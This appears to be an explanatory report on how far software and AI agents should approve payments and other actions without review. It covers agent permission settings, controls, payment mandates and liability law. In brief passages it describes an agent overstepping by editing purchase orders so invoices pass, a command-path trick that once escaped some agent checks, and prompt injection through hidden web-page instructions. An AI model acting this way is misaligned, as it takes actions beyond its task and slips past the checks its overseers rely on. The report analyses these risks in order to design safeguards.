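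According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a "don't ask again" choice lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but is permanent within that project for a shell command. The saved rule can also cover more than the command shown. In the documentation's example, the agent wants to run "npm test", and the user can choose not to be asked again about "npm test *", where the asterisk stands for anything that follows.

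Suppose a clerk at the invented firm clicks "always approve this kind of invoice" once a day. Each click is reasonable and spares her a few prompts. After a year she has granted about 250 standing permissions, and neither she nor the manager has reviewed them as a whole. She would probably have refused to approve the whole list at the start of the year.

A single choice or keypress can also approve more than the user intended. Claude Code's prompts for shell commands often include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so someone who wants to approve one command can hand over the review of every later one. According to Anthropic, when a user of older versions pressed Shift+Tab to leave the comment field on a file prompt, the program discarded the comment and approved the action for the rest of the session.

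An update can change how much control users have without any action on their part. According to its release notes, Anthropic added a prompt in early November 2026 that appeared before the agent sent the user's account e-mail address over the network. Six days later, the company replaced it with a narrower automatic refusal because the prompt was stopping other commands and scheduled jobs. The same release let small add-ons called mods use tools without a prompt, even where the user's rules required one, though rules that forbade a tool still applied. Forbidding an action is therefore a more reliable way to prevent it than requiring a prompt, since a rule that requires a prompt may cover less after an update.

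### Direct control or delegation

Pattie Maes, whose e-mail agents learned by watching their users, debated this kind of control with Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland at two conferences in 1997. A magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman wanted software to show people the things they were working on and let them act through quick, reversible steps. He thought users should be able to predict what the software would do and should feel responsible for the result, and that agents made both harder.

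Maes replied that people faced more information and tasks than they could handle by hand, and that most had no training in computers. They would have to delegate some of the work, even to an agent that made mistakes. But she agreed that an agent needed a well-designed interface that let its user understand and control it.

The finance manager can't handle 400 invoices a day by direct manipulation, so Maes was right about the need to delegate. Shneiderman's standard still applies to the settings. If she lowers the price limit from 3% to 2%, she should be able to see which of last month's invoices the software would have held at 2%.

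The Nest home thermostat adjusts the heating according to a schedule that it learns partly from the temperatures people set. People have to correct it without being able to understand what it is doing. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), by Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman, reports interviews with 23 people who lived with a Nest, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. The participants liked the device overall but found its learning less useful and less intuitive than they had expected, and several worked around the learning.

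The main difficulty was that the thermostat recorded what people did but not why. Someone who turns up the heating for a visiting grandmother may not want the same temperature next Tuesday. Yang and Newman suggested letting people mark a correction as an exception, so that the thermostat wouldn't learn from it. Their sample was small and covered one product, but the problem is the same for any software that learns from corrections. If a clerk holds the £4,820 invoice because of a dispute that will be over by Friday, the software may keep holding that supplier's invoices for months.

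The accounting software could let the manager choose whether a correction applies once or from now on. It could also show what it has learned in a sentence, such as "approves this supplier up to £150 over the order", and let her change the amount. Without such a sentence, she can only correct more invoices and see whether the software's behaviour changes.

### What each control prevents and where it fails

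A limit on the amount caps the loss from one mistake, and a limit on the type of action stops the software from doing things it should never do alone. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, even the one that skips the other checks. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use such rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, including deleting a folder and everything in it.

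Limits fail when the same action can go by another name. Until November 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code ran fewer checks on the file-copying command if the agent typed its full path, "/bin/cp", instead of "cp". At the invented firm, a weekly limit per supplier would fail the same way if the records listed one supplier under two names.

When users can set how far the software may intervene in each task, they can delegate one job without delegating all of them. Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, describes an e-mail assistant with separate settings for scheduling meetings and sending messages. He argues that without this choice, users who experience one failure will abandon the agent instead of restricting it. He gives no data for the claim, though it is consistent with the lasting loss of trust that Oh and colleagues measured after a single overstep. A task description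 can be too loose, since an agent told to match invoices to orders may edit the orders. The setting is safer if it names the records that the agent may change.

A preview shows the user a plan before the agent starts. In Yocco's example, a travel assistant responds to a cancelled flight by proposing a new one, a message to the hotel and an e-mail with the new itinerary. The user can accept the plan, edit it or take over. Yocco suggests a target of more than 85% of plans accepted unedited, but a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that a preview works, since people who don't read the plan also accept it. A better measure, which he also proposes, is to hide the preview and, ten seconds later, ask test participants to list the steps.

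A delay before execution lets people cancel a mistake easily, but only if someone is informed in the meantime. The invented firm pays its suppliers in a batch every Friday, so it has four days to reconsider an approval made on Monday but almost no time to reconsider one made on Friday morning. Requiring at least two working days between approval and payment would leave time to reconsider every approval, although some suppliers would wait an extra week for their money.

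Undo has to reverse everything the action changed. If an agent raises a purchase order from £4,700 to £4,820 and two later invoices pass against the higher figure, the software should restore the original amount, reopen those invoices and stop treating the approval as a precedent. Once the payment has gone out, undo can correct the accounts but can't bring back the money. Yocco recommends showing users how long they have to undo an action.

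He also recommends switching off automation for any task in which users undo more than 5% of actions, but advises companies to adjust his figures to their own risks. A 5% threshold would be far too high for invoices. The invented firm's software approves 97,912 a year, so people could reverse almost 4,900 of them without triggering the switch-off. The rate also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

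An activity log lets people find out what happened, but it prevents nothing by itself. At the invented firm it would record about 390 approvals a day, more than anyone would keep reading. It becomes useful if the manager can sort it by supplier or by the amount over the order, and if each entry names the rule, learned pattern or agent behind the approval. The agent must not be able to edit the log, or it will be unreliable when something has gone badly wrong.

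Permissions that expire would have stopped the payments for the cancelled cleaning contract, but someone has to answer the renewal prompts. If the firm had standing permissions for 600 suppliers and renewed each one every year, somebody would answer about 12 prompts a week and would soon say yes to all of them. Letting unused permissions lapse without asking would reduce the number of prompts.

An off switch needs to apply to work already under way. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, sessions already running in auto mode stayed in it until they ended, even if an administrator disabled it for the organisation. An agent left running overnight could therefore have continued in auto mode for hours after it was disabled.

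The invented firm also has to be able to manage with the software off. At ten minutes each, checking 400 invoices a day would take 67 hours and need about nine clerks. The firm is unlikely to have nine people free, since its clerks now receive only eight or nine held invoices a day. A manager who suspected a fault would have to choose between stopping payments to hundreds of suppliers and letting the software carry on. A switch from execute to suggest would be more practical, because the software would still find the documents and a clerk could quickly approve the urgent and simple invoices.

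### Signed payment mandates

The controls above depend on the agent's own software to enforce them. A signed mandate also lets other companies involved in a payment check the limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses such mandates.

A mandate is a digitally signed statement of what the user has authorised. The user's device signs the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an agent changes the price or the merchant after the user has signed, the check fails. In Google's first description of the protocol, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate" listing the exact items and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an "intent mandate" with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline.

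This protects against an agent that alters a purchase, and it gives the parties evidence if they later disagree about what the user authorised. However, the signature doesn't show that the user read the text or that the price was fair. An intent mandate for "office supplies up to £5,000" would have the same weakness as a rule that allows almost any shell command.

Google designed the protocol for purchases, so the invented firm would have to adapt it to suppliers who send a bill afterwards. When the buyer places the order, he could sign a mandate for 1,000 cartons at £4.70 each and no other charges. The bank or payment company could then refuse a payment of £4,820 even if the agent had edited the order in the accounting program, because it couldn't produce a new signature. If the buyer later agreed to pay for delivery, he would have to sign again.

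### Settings for the invented firm

The finance manager could combine these controls as follows. Any clerk may make a setting stricter immediately, because an overly strict setting causes false holds. Loosening a setting requires the person listed in the last column.

| Control | Setting | What it is for | Who may loosen it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | Execute up to £5,000 per invoice and £5,000 per supplier per week | Caps losses and catches split invoices | Finance director |
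| Price difference | Execute up to 3% and £100 over the order; above either limit, ask the buyer | Settles small questions cheaply | Finance manager |
| Price trend | Send to a clerk if the unit price is over 5% above the price a year ago | Catches a series of small rises | Finance manager |
| Depth by task | Prepare and suggest only for new suppliers and companies connected to a director | Keeps unfamiliar and sensitive cases with people | Finance director |
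| Forbidden actions | No edits to orders, bank details or the log | Protects the records that other checks use | Finance director |
| Delay | At least two working days from approval to payment | Leaves time to cancel | Finance manager |
| Undo | Reopens related invoices and removes the precedent | Stops one mistake from spreading | Nobody |
| Expiry | Learned permissions end with the contract, or after 12 months | Removes permissions that no longer fit | Finance manager |
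| Off switch | Any clerk can move all invoices to suggest, including those in progress | Stops a fault without stopping all payments | Finance manager restarts |
| Updates | New vendor defaults wait for acceptance | Prevents silent changes | Finance manager |

With these settings, the £120 difference on the £4,820 invoice exceeds the £100 limit, so the software asks the buyer whether he agreed to pay for delivery. If he did, it approves the invoice, which goes into the first payment batch at least two working days later. If he didn't, a clerk takes over. His answer applies only to this invoice.

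A month later, the settings would also have sent the carton supplier's second invoice to a clerk, even if the buyer had copied the latest price onto the order, because £4.95 a carton is 5.3% above the original £4.70.

The £100 limit is a guess that the manager should revisit after a month. If the buyer gets a dozen questions a day and says yes to all of them, the manager should raise the limit before the buyer stops reading them.

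## Who answers for an action nobody reviewed

Suppose the invented firm had not yet adopted those settings when a forged invoice for £4,820 arrived. It looked like the carton supplier's but gave a fraudster's bank account. The software approved it, and the manager released the payment on Friday with about 2,000 others, though nobody at the firm had read the invoice. The fraudster withdrew the money over the weekend.

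The firm has lost £4,820 unless it can recover the money from someone else. It also has to explain the payment to its owners and its auditor, and that task may fall to someone other than whoever bears the loss.

### Who bears the loss

An honest supplier would be easier to deal with than a forger. If the real supplier had overcharged by £120, the firm could demand the money back. In *Kelly v Solari* (1841), an English court held that a payer can recover a mistaken payment however careless he was, unless he meant to pay whether or not he owed the money. A supplier might argue that a firm with a 3% tolerance has chosen to pay small excesses whether or not it owes them. The firm could reply that it set the tolerance only to save a clerk's time.

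The forger has vanished, so the firm may turn to its bank, but the bank followed the manager's instructions. In the United States, a bank and a business customer can agree on a security procedure for payments. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to accept even a payment that nobody authorised. British banks must reimburse many victims of payment fraud, but the only businesses covered by that scheme are very small ones, so a firm with £50 million of orders a year would not qualify.

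The firm has a claim against the software vendor only if the software failed to do something the contract promised. If the vendor promised to compare each invoice with its order, and the software did so, the vendor kept its promise. A promise to check bank details against the supplier's record would help the firm much more. Vendors also commonly cap what they will pay. If the cap is one year's fees and the firm pays £20,000 a year, the cap would cover the loss from this forgery but not all of the £24,000 the firm lost when its software misread delivery quantities.

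The law firm Goodwin considers disputes between users and providers of payment agents the main legal risk, because American statutes don't resolve them. Courts have to decide case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In one of its examples, an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller can argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. The invented firm could similarly argue that its instruction to "pay invoices that match their orders" didn't cover forged invoices.

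That leaves the manager, whom the firm can discipline. But the firm is unlikely to recover £4,820 from her after asking her to check 2,000 lines at once. Unless it is insured against this kind of fraud, it will probably bear the loss itself.

### When a program makes the contract

A firm generally can't disown a transaction just because no employee saw it. The main US text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. In their comments, the drafters treat such a program as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the state's version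 of one provision, two such programs can make a contract even if no individual knew about it.

Under such a law, a firm can owe money because of an agent's edit. If the invented firm's agent changes the purchase order from £4,700 to £4,820 inside the accounting program, the firm still owes only what it agreed to pay. If the agent also sends the new order to the supplier and the supplier accepts it, the firm may have agreed to the higher price.

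The Act's provision on errors protects people who deal with someone else's automated system. Suppose a woman ordering from an automated shop types 1,000 instead of 100. She can cancel if the shop's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, but she must report it promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. A shop can avoid these cancellations by showing customers a confirmation screen.

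This provision doesn't help a firm whose own agent orders 1,000 by mistake. If the two sides agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, that side may avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies.

That law can hold owners to bad deals their machines make. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange had led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. The majority considered what the profiting trader's programmer had known when he wrote his program, and found that he hadn't intended to exploit a mistake.

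This test suits a program with fixed rules. If a model has learned from 100,000 invoices, nobody may have considered the case that went wrong. The 1999 comments on the American law mention that programs might one day learn from experience, and that it would then be up to courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

### Payments from household accounts

American consumers have more protection than firms, but it may not cover mistakes by AI agents. Regulation E, which governs electronic transfers from household accounts, limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains that, after the loss or theft of a card or password, the limit is $50 if she reports the transfer within two days of discovering it and $500 if she reports it within 60 days, with no limit after that. The bank has to prove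 that she authorised the transfer.

The rule has an exception for people the consumer trusted with her card or password. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official text, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, she is fully liable if such a person exceeds the authority she gave, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The text defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither.

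A bank customer may have to bear the loss when her software agent makes a mistaken transfer. If the company behind the agent counts as the person who made the transfer, she is responsible for its mistakes because she gave it her password. If the agent is only her tool, she made the transfer herself. She might do better to argue that the transfer was "incorrect". Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that banks can also be liable for incorrect transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if a thief obtained the password by fraud, but this may not cover a thief who hijacks the agent by hiding instructions on a web page, because he gets the agent to use the password without ever obtaining it himself.

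Goodwin considers it largely settled how losses are divided between banks and customers. Under Goodwin's reading, a customer is responsible for an agent if she has given it her credentials. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, says it is uncertain how the law applies to agents, although its members would gain from that reading.

Some banks are trying to settle the question by contract. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026 treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan Chase doesn't let outside agents log in with a customer's password, and its terms from January 2027 add that a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. But the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, doesn't let consumers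 waive their rights under it. These terms will therefore hold only to the extent that a court agrees the law already treats such transfers as authorised. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports that American Express has instead committed to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network.

Regulation E doesn't cover a firm's invoices, but contract terms like these could. The National Law Review article suggests that banks consider adding them to treasury management agreements, which govern business accounts.

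The British government has asked whether the existing payment rules on consent, authentication and liability suit AI agents. Its consultation closed on 6 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026). Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives an example close to the invented firm's, in which a user tells an agent to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved order. The user has consented to the instruction, but perhaps not to every payment the agent makes under it.

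### What an auditor needs to see

Even if the firm accepts the loss, its auditor will want to know who approved the payment. The most detailed rules apply to companies listed in the United States. The Securities Exchange Act requires them to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A manager gives specific authorisation by approving one invoice, and general authorisation by adopting a rule for all invoices within 3% of their orders. The law therefore doesn't require a person to look at each invoice. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on them.

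The invented firm would face these rules only if it were listed in America or belonged to a group that was. As a British company, it still has to keep records that show and explain its transactions.

A signature on a bundle of invoice papers doesn't prove that the signer read them carefully. The first American standard for auditing companies' internal controls, issued in 2004 and since replaced, included a warning about this. A fixed rule is easier to test, because an auditor can run a few invoices through it. Under the current standard, the auditor can rely on an earlier year's test of a fully automated control if the control hasn't changed and the company effectively controls access and changes to its programs.

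Software that keeps learning doesn't meet that condition. If the invented firm retrains its model every month, a test in March shows little about an approval in September. The auditor would need to know which version made the decision and what input it received.

| What approved the invoice | Evidence to keep | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clerk | Her spending limit and what she checked | A click doesn't show that she read the invoice |
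| A fixed rule | The rule, who adopted it and every change | The rule may no longer suit the firm |
| A learned model | The version, its score, the action threshold and who set it | Retraining can change the decision |
| A language model applying a policy | The version, the policy, the documents it received and its answer | The same invoice may get a different answer next time |

The evidence has to include the agent's instructions as they stood when it acted. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, describe a company whose agent received altered instructions before a payment went out, and ask who could then show what the company had approved. They suggest that firms may have to redesign controls that assume a human clicks "approve", rather than extend them to agents.

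The record should also show whether a person or the software approved the action. If software approves an invoice but the log lists the manager as the approver, the auditor will believe that someone reviewed it when nobody did.

### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

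The £4,820 invoice comes from a company, so approving it isn't a decision about a person. An invoice from a self-employed cleaner might be different. If software held up her only income for two months, she could argue that it significantly affected her.

An organisation can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score, it argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the scoring was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on the score. Otherwise, it's possible that neither company would have had to explain the refusal, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

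Britain loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, but they must inform the person and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so approval by a clerk who accepts every recommendation without reading it may not count as human involvement.

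Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as judging people's creditworthiness or selecting job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Approving supplier invoices isn't on the list, but using AI to monitor and evaluate employees is. An AI system that scored the invented firm's clerks on how many planted invoices they caught could therefore be high-risk, even though the system that pays the suppliers isn't.

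| Rule | Does it cover an ordinary supplier invoice? | What it mainly affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Yes, if both sides agreed to deal electronically | Whether the firm is bound by its software's actions |
| Regulation E | No | Transfers from household accounts |
| US internal control rules | Yes, at listed companies | Evidence that management authorised the payment |
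| GDPR Article 22 and the UK's 2025 Act | Rarely | Refusals of loans, jobs or benefits |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Listed high-risk uses |

### Software that may approve but not refuse

Some laws treat refusals more strictly than approvals. California's 2024 health insurance law, SB 1120, covers software that helps insurers decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Such software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care for lack of medical necessity (AGORA's archived text, *California SB 1120*, 2024). Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the patient's history and circumstances, but the insurer's ordinary staff may approve a request.

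The law doesn't clearly allow software to approve care. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity", which could include approvals, for a health professional. But the law explicitly bans software only from denying, delaying or changing care, so an insurer has a good argument that its software may approve it.

California has set the threshold in Horvitz's rule so high that software can never refuse a claim on its own, however confident it is, because patients who are refused may go without care and rarely appeal. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) quotes state senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law, as saying that insurers denied more than 49 million claims nationwide in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, or about 98,000 at most. These figures cover all denials, so they don't show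 how many involved software or were wrong.

A wrong approval also harms someone. A patient may have an operation she didn't need, and other customers pay for it through their premiums. Kabbage's automatic approvals cost public money. A refused patient receives a letter, but these losses are easy to overlook because they are spread over many people, most of whom never learn about them.

An approve-only rule also makes the feedback problem worse, because nobody has to look at what the software approves. California's law partly addresses this. It requires insurers to review the software's performance and outcomes periodically, and it forbids the software to harm patients "directly or indirectly", which seems to include harm from a wrong approval.

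Treating refusals more strictly is easiest to justify when a refusal seriously harms one person and the insurer can absorb a wrong approval. With invoices, however, a false hold makes a supplier wait, while a false approval can cost the firm £4,820. A law that let software pay invoices but not hold them would have allowed payment of the forged invoice and prevented the software from holding the next one.

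People can refuse claims as automatically as software does. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said its process sped up payment for routine tests. California's law requires the professional to consider each patient's circumstances, which would be hard to do that quickly.

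### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the manager's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them. At the invented firm, the manager's name is on the batch, but she didn't choose the software, set its threshold or have time to read 2,000 invoices.

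In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies do harm because they make it easier to adopt a faulty system and to blame the human overseer when it fails. Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The invented firm could offer its clerk's results on the planted invoices as evidence.

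One argument for holding a particular person responsible is that otherwise nobody has much reason to be careful. Some experimental support comes from *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. California's law applies the same idea by requiring a letter refusing care to give the doctor who requested it the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

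Making a named person responsible works only if that person can change the outcome. British banking rules make named senior managers responsible for parts of a bank. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and many couldn't use their accounts. Five years later, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly. Unlike the employees who answered customers' calls, he had the authority to question the supplier and to advise against going ahead.

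At the invented firm, the finance manager should therefore answer for the tolerance and the action threshold, and the finance director for the £5,000 limit. A clerk should answer only for invoices she had time to examine. After the forged invoice, the auditor should first question whoever let the software pay a new bank account without a phone call. If nobody made that decision and the firm kept the vendor's default, the finance director has to explain why.
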